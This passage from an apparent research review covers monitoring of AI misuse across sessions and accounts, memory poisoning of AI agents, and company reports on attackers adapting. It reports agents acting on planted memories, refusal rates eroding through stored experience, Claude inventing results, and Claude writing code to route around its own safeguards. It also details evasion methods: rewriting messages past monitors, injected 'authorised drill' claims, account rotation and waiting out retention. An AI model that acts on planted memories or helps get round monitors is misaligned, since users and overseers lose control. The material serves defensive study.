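All three detectors used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session separately and raised an alarm if any session broke the rules. The second read the full log in order. The third read only the 50 messages that a separate program had ranked as most unusual, much like the buffer of Brown and colleagues.

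A judge that assessed one session at a time found every attack in the original scenarios, so Azarafrooz built a harder set. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the user's messages in each session the judge had flagged, until the judge let the session pass or six attempts had failed. The rewrites kept details such as file names and web addresses. They hid 12 of the 26 attacks completely from the single-session judge.

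| Detector | Attacks found, original set | Attacks found, harder set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The detector that saw the full log did no better than the one that saw a single session at a time. Even the longest log filled only 15% of the model's input limit, so lack of space wasn't the reason. The full log revealed five of the 12 hidden attacks, but it also made the detector miss six attacks that the single-session detector caught, apparently because a few odd sessions looked unimportant among dozens of routine ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar result from software development, where an agent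 spread a hidden task over many code changes. Monitors that simply saw more history missed the task, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

A monitor that reads users' messages is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Some CSTM-Bench attacks include text that is harmless to the working agent but addresses whoever reviews the log. Others end with a session in which the attacker claims that all the earlier activity was an authorised drill. The benchmark gives no credit to a detector that accepts this claim.

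CSTM-Bench is too small to rank the detectors with confidence. The selected-messages detector found 19 of 26 attacks, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 54% to 86%. The full-log detector found 13, which is compatible with a rate from 32% to 68%. Comparing them attack by attack is more informative. The selected-messages detector found seven attacks that the full-log detector missed, and missed one that the full-log detector found. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz likewise asks readers to treat the numbers as directional.

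There are other reasons for caution. The data is synthetic, and the detectors and the rewriting program all relied on Anthropic's Claude models. Azarafrooz works at a company, Intrinsec AI, and proposes the design that did best. The rewriting program tailored its messages only to the single-session judge. Nobody tried to write messages that the ranking program would overlook, so the result of 19 of 26 was against an attacker who had adapted to a different defence. Work on image classifiers suggests that adapting to the defence being tested can make a large difference.

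### Why false alarms decide what is usable

A detector's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of users who are attackers. If that share is π, the detector catches a share D of attackers, and it wrongly flags a share F of harmless users, then the share of flagged users who really are attackers is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a service has a million users and 100 of them are attackers, so π is 0.01%. A detector that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and 9,999 harmless users, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

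The table extends this example. The middle columns keep the detection rate at 90%. The last two are for a detector with an AUC of 0.86, the best Brown and colleagues reported. Those two columns are based on the assumption that the detector's scores follow two equally wide bell curves, one for attackers and one for everyone else.

| Harmless users wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Attackers caught, 90% detector | Share of alarms that are correct | Attackers caught, AUC 0.86 | Share of alarms that are correct |
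|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% | 21 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% | 1 | 1.4% |

An AUC of 0.86 is an average over every threshold, including lenient ones that would flag a third of all users. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small share of harmless traffic, which makes the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate a key figure. In this example, a company willing to review about 1,000 harmless accounts would catch six out of 100 attackers, despite the AUC of 0.86.

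The more queries an honest user sends, the more likely a detector is to wrongly flag at least one, by the same formula that helps persistent attackers. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of queries, the rate Chen and colleagues chose, and errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. A company that bans users only after three flags, or after a certain number within a month, will ban fewer honest users, but it also lets attackers keep trying after their first flag.

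False alarms aren't spread evenly over users either. Disease researchers and computer security testers ask many of the questions an attacker would. In CSTM-Bench, even the most accurate detector raised false alarms on 21% of harmless scenarios that resembled attacks. If 1% of the million users did such work and the same rate applied to them, the detector would raise about 2,100 false alarms about them, even if it raised none about anyone else.

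A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose reviewers examine everyone flagged by the detector with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, and their review has the same error rates. About 81 attackers and 100 harmless users would remain flagged, so nearly half of the final alarms would be correct. This only works if the review uses different evidence. If a virologist's questions triggered the detector, a reviewer who reads the same questions may flag them too, whereas a confirmed university affiliation could show that the virologist is harmless.

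The strength of evidence needed to act on an alarm depends on the response. A ban is a serious penalty for an innocent user, so it requires strong evidence. Weaker evidence can justify a setting that makes the model refuse more borderline requests, such as the one OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra, because it harms an innocent user less. This setting also suits decomposition attacks, because the attacker needs several answers and the defender only has to withhold enough of them to stop the attack.

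### Many accounts, one attacker

All per-user detectors depend on the defender knowing which requests come from the same person. If an attacker sends 12 sub-questions from 12 accounts, each account contains only one harmless-looking prompt. The buffer then has nothing to accumulate, and the defender must judge prompts one at a time, which achieved an AUC of 0.60 to 0.76 in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

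They accept this limit but argue that per-user monitoring is still worth having, because opening accounts takes effort and may require new payment details or phone numbers. Switching between accounts can also look odd, for instance if several new accounts each ask one specialised question and then stop. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, though Anthropic didn't specify how the attackers divided their work among accounts.

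A defender can also search for related requests across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers a company with tens of thousands of users and an attacker who can open any number of accounts. The attacker uses each account to ask an agent to do one innocent-looking part of a hacking task. The paper's monitor groups similar transcripts from different users and looks for suspicious groups. *Magnet* (2026) takes another approach to misuse over many sessions, based on how capabilities accumulate.

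*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* identifies a limit on detection that improving the monitor cannot remove. The paper adapts a monitor that groups transcripts across accounts, then compares two cases in which the visible traffic is the same. In one, the accounts in a group belong to people who pool their answers. In the other, they belong to strangers interested in the same subject. Because the monitor receives the same input in both cases, it must either flag both groups, including the strangers, or flag neither and miss the coalition.

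Only outside information can distinguish the two cases, and identity checks are the most direct source of it. Brown and colleagues suggest that AI companies could make disposable accounts harder to obtain by verifying customers' identities, as know-your-customer rules require banks to do. These checks would help against one person with 12 accounts, but much less against 12 people working together, because each account would belong to a different real person. They also would not help a company whose customer sends half of the sub-questions to a competitor, unless the companies shared records.

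Keeping and sharing such records also reduces privacy for users who are not attackers. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and they reduced the risk by keeping only numbers derived from each picture. That is harder with language, because finding the parts of a hidden task requires interpreting what people wrote. A buffer of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts would also, by design, collect the messages many people would least want a company to keep, such as questions about drugs, weapons or self-harm asked out of worry or curiosity.

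One compromise is to analyse groups of conversations instead of individual users. Clio, a privacy-preserving system for studying how people use AI, groups millions of conversation snippets and can reveal coordinated abuse. But as Brown and colleagues note, its developers published no figures on how well it detects such abuse.

Another compromise is to delete records after a fixed period, but patient attackers can then evade the monitor. If a service erases everything after 30 days, an attacker with 12 sub-questions could wait for each record to be erased before sending the next question. The attacker would finish in about 11 months, and the service would never have two of the questions on file at once. Keeping records for a year would make the same plan take 11 years, but the service would hold a year of every user's most sensitive questions.

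## What changes when the AI system itself keeps memory between sessions?

In the cases discussed so far, only the attacker and the defender have carried information from one session to the next. Many AI agents now keep their own records so that users don't have to re-explain their preferences and projects every day. An attacker who gets a false note into those records may not need to come back, because the agent will read the note again in later sessions.

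### Where an agent stores things

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay fixed while people use it. Its memory between sessions is text stored outside the model, which software adds to the model's input when it seems relevant. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps this text in ordinary files, including MEMORY.md for long-term notes, USER.md for a profile of the user, AGENTS.md for standing instructions and TOOLS.md for habits in using tools. Other agents keep facts in a database that they search by meaning, or in documents that several agents share. Many also save skills, which are written procedures for kinds of tasks they have done before.

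*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text can enter these stores. The agent may read an instruction to remember a fact. It may have a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. The software may condense a long conversation into notes when the conversation nears the input limit. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a skill. In the last three cases the model chooses what to keep, possibly just after reading a stranger's email.

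Dash and colleagues planted text in two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that ran on the same model. The text entered memory 34% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once there, it influenced a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, which makes the memory useful but also easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search.

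### What wiping the memory hides

Suppose an AI office assistant summarises a web page about stationery on Monday. The page falsely states that the user always wants green paper. The summary is accurate, but the assistant also saves the claim as a preference. When the user asks it to order paper on Thursday, it orders green paper.

A test that wipes the memory after each episode would pass the assistant twice. In the Monday episode it wrote a good summary. In the Thursday episode it would start with an empty memory and order ordinary white paper. The mistake only appears when Thursday's session starts with Monday's memory. In symbols, the memory after session t is

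$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

where τ_t is everything that happened in the session and U is the software that updates the memory. Session t + 1 should start from M_t. Replacing M_t with an empty memory removes the only route by which Monday can affect Thursday.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) removed an agent's accumulated memory and asked the same questions separately, and the attack success rate dropped substantially.

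### Planting and triggering

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of stored state: the conversation so far, a memory and a library of skills. It used 1,896 test cases with simulated tools and seven models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen3.5-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4. In each case, the agent came across the attacker's text while handling one request, and a harmless later request gave the text a chance to take effect. In the direct attack used for comparison, the agent had to come across the text and act on it within a single request. The study used fixed rules to check whether the agent had carried out the harmful action with the attacker's details.

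The table shows the average ASR over the seven models.

| What the attacker plants | Direct attack | Through the conversation | Through memory | Through skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction that waits for a later request | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to get a missing detail from the user first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

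A low score against direct attacks is therefore weak evidence about what happens once the text is in storage. But the averages don't show how widely results varied between models. Waiting instructions saved as skills succeeded 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues also wrote a separate attack template for each kind of state, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap between columns.

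The planting and triggering steps of an attack can fail independently. When the attack used waiting instructions aimed at memory, the agents updated their memory in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. False information entered memory or skills in 68.0% of runs, and then worked 73.2% of the time. Attacks that use false information don't require the agent to do anything the user didn't ask for. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted the product whose number the attacker had supplied. The user here is innocent, so a detector that tracks users across sessions would be monitoring the victim instead of the attacker.

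An attack can also succeed after its first trigger fails. The main results come from two requests in one session, so the researchers took cases where planting had worked but the attack had failed, and sent another harmless request in a new session. Among cases where waiting instructions had been planted in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, this raised the success rate from 41.0% to 85.6%. Two independent tries at 41% would have reached only 65%, so repetition alone does not explain the increase. With skills, the extra request added less than two percentage points.

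Measuring each stage separately also shows where a model's resistance comes from. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured planting, retrieval and use in turn. When the planted text concerned actions, such as where to upload files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it 6.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5. But when the researchers put such a memory into the store themselves and the next request was on a related subject, Claude acted on it in 60% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 79%. Claude was protected mainly by rarely saving the text, which would not help if a false memory arrived by another route. The memory software retrieved the planted text for 3% to 18% of unrelated requests, compared with at least 90% of related ones.

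An attack's success also depends on what else is in the memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) chained AgentDojo tasks into runs of up to 60 sessions, planted one piece of text near the start and tracked its effect in five memory systems. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the planted text competed with them for retrieval, and its effect shrank on every system. On Letta, the attack's success rate fell from about 15% of later tasks to zero. Starting a test with an empty memory can therefore exaggerate an attack's effect. On Memora, the most vulnerable system, the attack worked in only 5.3% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of runs.

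### Corruption with no attacker

An agent's memory can also go wrong through ordinary use. A user in a hurry might say "just send it, no need to check with me" about one email, and the agent might save this as a general rule.

In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw with four models. They had GPT-5.4 write everyday 24-message conversations in English and Chinese, then made four more versions of each conversation, each with one injected instruction. After each conversation, they checked what the agent had changed in its files.

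Their Harm Score rates each changed file from 0 to 3 on three questions: whether the edit weakens the need for the user's permission (A), widens the use of tools (T), or lets the agent skip checks and act alone (U). A set of rules assigns the ratings. The score averages the three, multiplies by a weight W for the file's importance and adds up the files:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \sum_f W_f \cdot \frac{h_A(f)+h_T(f)+h_U(f)}{3}$$

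Long-term memory, standing instructions and tool habits each have a weight of 3. Files about the user and the agent's identity have a weight of 2, and short-term notes have a weight of 1. An edit to MEMORY.md with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 would add 4 points.

| Model | Ordinary conversation | Least harmful injected version | Most harmful injected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03 | 4.64 |
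| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73 | 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66 | 4.96 |

Most of the risky edits were in MEMORY.md and the folder of short-term notes, followed by USER.md, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md.

These scores probably overstate the problem in normal use, because the scripts follow patterns chosen for their risk, such as "confirmation erosion", in which the need for the user's approval gradually weakens. When Xu and colleagues built 50 conversations from real users' chats, the scores were lower on all four models, though still above zero. The score also rates only the text of an edit, not whether the agent later did anything unsafe. Seven people checked 40 edits, and the score flagged 87% of those the majority considered risky, but it also often flagged edits they thought minor.

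On every model, ordinary conversation scored between the least and most harmful injected versions, so the final score alone could not show whether an attacker had been involved. A long test therefore needs a second run with the same ordinary work and no attacker. Any decline in that run is degradation, and the additional harm in the attacked run is the effect of the attack. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because banning an attacker's account does not fix an agent that overgeneralises from its own user's remarks.

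### Does a safety test expire?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that test results now stay valid after release because developers freeze a model's weights before testing it, so users get the same model that the testers examined. Under continual learning, the weights would keep changing in response to use, and users would soon have a different model from the one tested.

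The essay's example is a coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Testing the assistant continuously might not solve the problem, because it could learn from the tests how to pass them.

The essay explicitly excludes memory from this argument because looking up a stored document leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can also delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from the weights. By the essay's own account, continual learning at scale has not yet reached the leading models, so the argument covers few of today's products.

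A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because its answers also depend on the stored text in its input. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with fixed weights and a growing memory of past harmless tasks. Afterwards, every model carried out a larger share of harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude is small on its own, but the rate rose in all 21 comparisons.

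The stored experience consisted of examples of completing tasks, and it seems to have made the agents more inclined to act than to refuse. Their rates didn't return to the original level as they gained more experience. Longer input didn't cause the change. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38% and Claude's 17%, almost the same as at the start.

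*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of saving strategies from ordinary programming tasks, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Its rate of successful harmful answers rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused didn't produce working harmful code.

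The essay's claim that test results expire therefore also applies to agents with growing memories. Its claim about repair applies less well, because people can read and delete stored text. But deleting one bad entry may not be enough. In the MemoryDojo runs, agents sometimes acted on planted text and then saved a record of what they had done, creating new copies of it. With the strongest attacks on a system called A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one such copy.

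### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to record where each stored text came from and trust some sources less. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory product made by his own company. After he added 360 plainly worded false statements, about 1.2% of the stored text, the system answered 30% of questions correctly, down from 85%. A filter that caught 83% of ordinary prompt injections caught none of these statements, because the only thing wrong with them was that they were false.

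Aegis also ranks stored texts by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. A trusted text beats an untrusted one only if the untrusted text's advantage in similarity is less than

$$\frac{w_t \cdot 0.7}{w_s}$$

where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity, and 0.7 is the difference in trust between the two sources. At the product's default weights this limit was 0.175. The false statements repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, and the defence had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then raised the limit to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But in a separate test with no attack, where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the same setting cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. He suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this.

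*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) lets the agent read untrusted text but uses the record of sources to block sensitive actions that rest on it, even after the agent has summarised or rewritten it. This stopped every attack in three simulated workloads and added less than a millisecond per operation. The researchers left testing against attacks that adapt to the defence for future work, so the result is comparable to the near-perfect scores that other defences had before anyone adapted attacks to them.

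Another approach is to review each change to memory before it takes effect. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, had a language model score new memories on a checklist that included their source and potential for harm, then screen them again at retrieval. Without a defence, 98% of planted texts entered memory and about 60% changed the agent's behaviour. With the strictest checklist and the second screen, fewer than 12% changed behaviour on three of the four models, and 20% did on Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. On one agent, the defence lowered answer quality by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the study reused attacks designed for undefended agents.

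Attackers can undo much of a defence's benefit by adapting to it. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a warning in the system prompt against saving memories from outside documents, which reduced the success rate of planting memories in Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%. An attack adapted to the warning raised the rate to 64.6%. Neither attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same warning.

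Reviewing changes had a much larger drawback when the corruption involved no attacker. StateGuard, a reviewer that Xu and colleagues built, checks each edit after a conversation and reverses those it classifies as risky. Its most effective version cut the average Harm Score to between 0.03 and 0.14 for less than half a cent per conversation, but it also reversed 49% to 61% of the harmless edits. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead, which would preserve more of the harmless ones but interrupt the user often.

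The simplest defence is to erase the agent's memory. Starting a new chat is not enough because the stored files survive, as the extra triggers in new sessions showed. Erasing everything removes the planted text, but also all the agent has learned about its user. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a less drastic option, in which the system keeps dated copies of the memory and a log of every change. A developer who finds a false entry can then restore the last copy made before it was added. The user loses only what the agent saved after that copy, though this could be three months of work if the entry went unnoticed for that long.

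## What happens between attackers and defenders over months?

Over months, attackers lose accounts and open new ones, while companies retrain classifiers, fix known jailbreaks and replace their models. Most public evidence about this comes from AI companies' own reports on people who misused their products. A few experiments have measured how quickly defences weaken and how well an update restores them.

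### An operation that its own persistence gave away

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

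The group told Claude that its members worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. It also split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and its software kept track of progress across sessions on different days. This worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. A test made of separate episodes would contain no sustained activity to detect.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It does not give the number of accounts or the date the operation began. The group carried work from one session to the next, but Anthropic describes no change in the group's methods after the first bans, so the case offers no evidence that the group learned from them.

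### Millions of requests through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often distill their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

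Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

A single request often looked harmless, but coordinated accounts revealed the campaigns by sending tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same few skills. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. The fastest change of plan Anthropic saw was a response to a product launch rather than a ban. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

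All three companies reappear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation. The number of exchanges had grown. Anthropic attributes over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The two companies generated some of this traffic by secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude.

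Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

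Attackers can send a large number of requests while keeping the volume from each account low. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Many ordinary users send more than that, so limits on individual accounts would hardly have slowed Moonshot down. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, using account metadata and classifiers trained to recognise this kind of extraction.

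These campaigns show that a well-funded attacker can easily afford many accounts, but distillation is an unusual kind of misuse because it requires a huge number of answers, each of which can be harmless. Someone who wants instructions for one dangerous task has no reason to send millions of requests.

### What attackers did after a refusal or a ban

The clearest case of an attacker deliberately learning involves an AI lab that Anthropic doesn't name. The lab wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps the model writes out before its answer, which is valuable for training other models. It sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and the vast majority failed. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. The average success rate across the first requests would have made the safeguard look strong, although the lab needed only a few successes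 to continue.

Zhipu, another of the seven companies, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable but gave up after the model's safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

The example with the clearest dates began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer service. For requests that Claude would refuse, the platform already used a competitor's model.

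Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The operator then changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and added an automatic test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

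The table gives nine campaigns from Anthropic's three reports.

| Campaign | Period reported | Accounts | Change after refusals or bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group | Ten-day investigation from September 2025 | Not given | None described |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before February 2026 | About 24,000 | New accounts replaced banned ones |
| Xiaomi, distillation | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | None described |
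| Alibaba, distillation | May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Traffic moved to the second pool |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek, later campaigns | May to July 2026 | 5,380 for Moonshot in one ten-day period | Got around a control that hides Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu, distillation | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day period | Moved to models with weaker safeguards |
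| Biology platform | From May 2026 | Not given | Returned under new identities and rerouted forbidden requests |
| Iranian malware developer | Not given | 16 single-user organisations | Split work across smaller sessions |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Not given | 29 | Rotated between accounts |

In four of the nine campaigns, the attackers got around or avoided a safeguard by changing their method. In three, they only replaced or rotated accounts, and in two Anthropic describes no change. Only the biology platform case includes dates that show an attacker adapting over weeks. The evidence that attackers persist is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they learn.

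The two reports on distillation suggest some learning over a longer period. In the February report, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. By July, it could recover the original reasoning despite the control meant to hide it. Anthropic responded with further restrictions in Fable 5.1, which stop new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The reports don't establish which defensive change, if any, led DeepSeek to adopt the new method.

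The Iranian malware developer made a simpler change, breaking the project into pieces and spreading them over later sessions. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently after the change. This example of decomposition by a real attacker supports testing safeguards against linked sessions.

OpenAI has also described attackers who return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) labelled the influence operation STORM-2035 "recidivist" in June 2025, and OpenAI gave the same label to another operation, "Stop News", in October. A tip from OpenAI about a returning operator later helped Anthropic find the operator's campaign of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

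Other OpenAI cases look more like growth in volume. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social networks. Such code helps an operation grow but doesn't make it better at getting past the model's refusals.

A refusal can also fail to prevent harm even if the attacker never gets past it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had it edit internal status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI banned the account, but the operation apparently had hundreds of staff and access to other AI models. Zhipu and the biology platform also turned to other models, so a safeguard that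 works for one company may only move the attacker to another model.

### What the companies have reason to say

These companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect most of the account data behind them. In reporting the distillation campaigns, Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The espionage report argues that Claude's hacking abilities also make it crucial for defence. The September report calls for identity checks and data retention, and presents attackers' moves to weaker models as proof that its safeguards work.

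Anthropic's admissions of failure are easier to believe because they don't help its case. In one surveillance operation, Claude refused to write a report on people the Chinese authorities considered a threat to stability, but the user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In another, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic also reports that Claude sometimes invented results during the 2025 espionage operation, including login details that didn't work.

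OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. OpenAI has an interest in saying so. It had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. It is cautious about the harm these networks caused, noting in its February 2026 report that figures for the scams came mainly from the scammers' own messages.

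Anthropic describes the September cases as the most notable and novel it found, so the share that involved learning doesn't apply to misuse in general. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this larger set also contains only accounts the company caught. An attacker who sends a few requests and adapts well is less likely to appear in any of these reports than one who sends millions.

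Stolen access makes detection even harder. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. The hacker rotated between keys and blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. According to Anthropic, the hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. A monitor that keeps a record for each account would have mixed the hacker's requests with an innocent customer's, and banning the account would have cut off both.

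### How fast a detector goes out of date

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers know which prompts are attacks. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and ran it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

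The jailbreaks were universal, meaning they worked on a wide range of harmful requests with little or no change. A higher miss rate greatly benefits an attacker who can choose among many of them. If 20 jailbreaks each have a 0.2% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one does is 4%. If each has a 5.5% chance, it is 68%. These figures assume that misses are independent, and the model behind the detector might still refuse a request that gets through.

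Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. Each week they had the detector label the new prompts, then added those prompts to its training data as if every label were correct. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, this reduced the miss rate over the period from 4% to 0.3%. It worked as well as weekly retraining with human labels for all the earlier prompts.

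A detector can learn from its own labels if jailbreaks change slowly. It catches this week's slightly altered versions, and training on them helps it catch next week's. But if it misses an entirely new kind of jailbreak, it labels that jailbreak harmless and may learn to miss similar ones.

To catch new kinds of jailbreak, Piet and colleagues added a second method that tests what a prompt does. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it came with, attaches it to several requests already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts, so it was less accurate overall than the self-trained detector. But it found some attacks that the detector had missed, which makes it more useful for alerting human analysts than for blocking users automatically.

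The main limitation is that Piet and colleagues assumed attackers who don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. They also left out multi-turn attacks and attacks written by optimisation programs. Part of the timeline is simulated, with each jailbreak's daily frequency depending on votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. The result therefore shows that a detector can keep up with the gradual spread of public jailbreaks from 2023, but not how it would perform against someone who tests new wording on it every day. The adaptive attacks on other classifiers give good reason to expect worse results in that case.

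### Blocking a whole method after one example

A company can also update its defences as soon as it sees a new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *RAPID RESPONSE* because no defence had proved invulnerable, and attackers had publicly broken even one of the best within hours of its release. They tested the approach on three models that are now old, including GPT-4o.

The researchers used six jailbreak methods and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per method, covering different harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations and a set of harmless prompts to retrain the classifier that checks users' messages.

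The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on unfamiliar variants, such as the same trick with the request encoded differently. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before, though Peng and colleagues note that this was partly because its training data included harmless prompts from the same source as the test.

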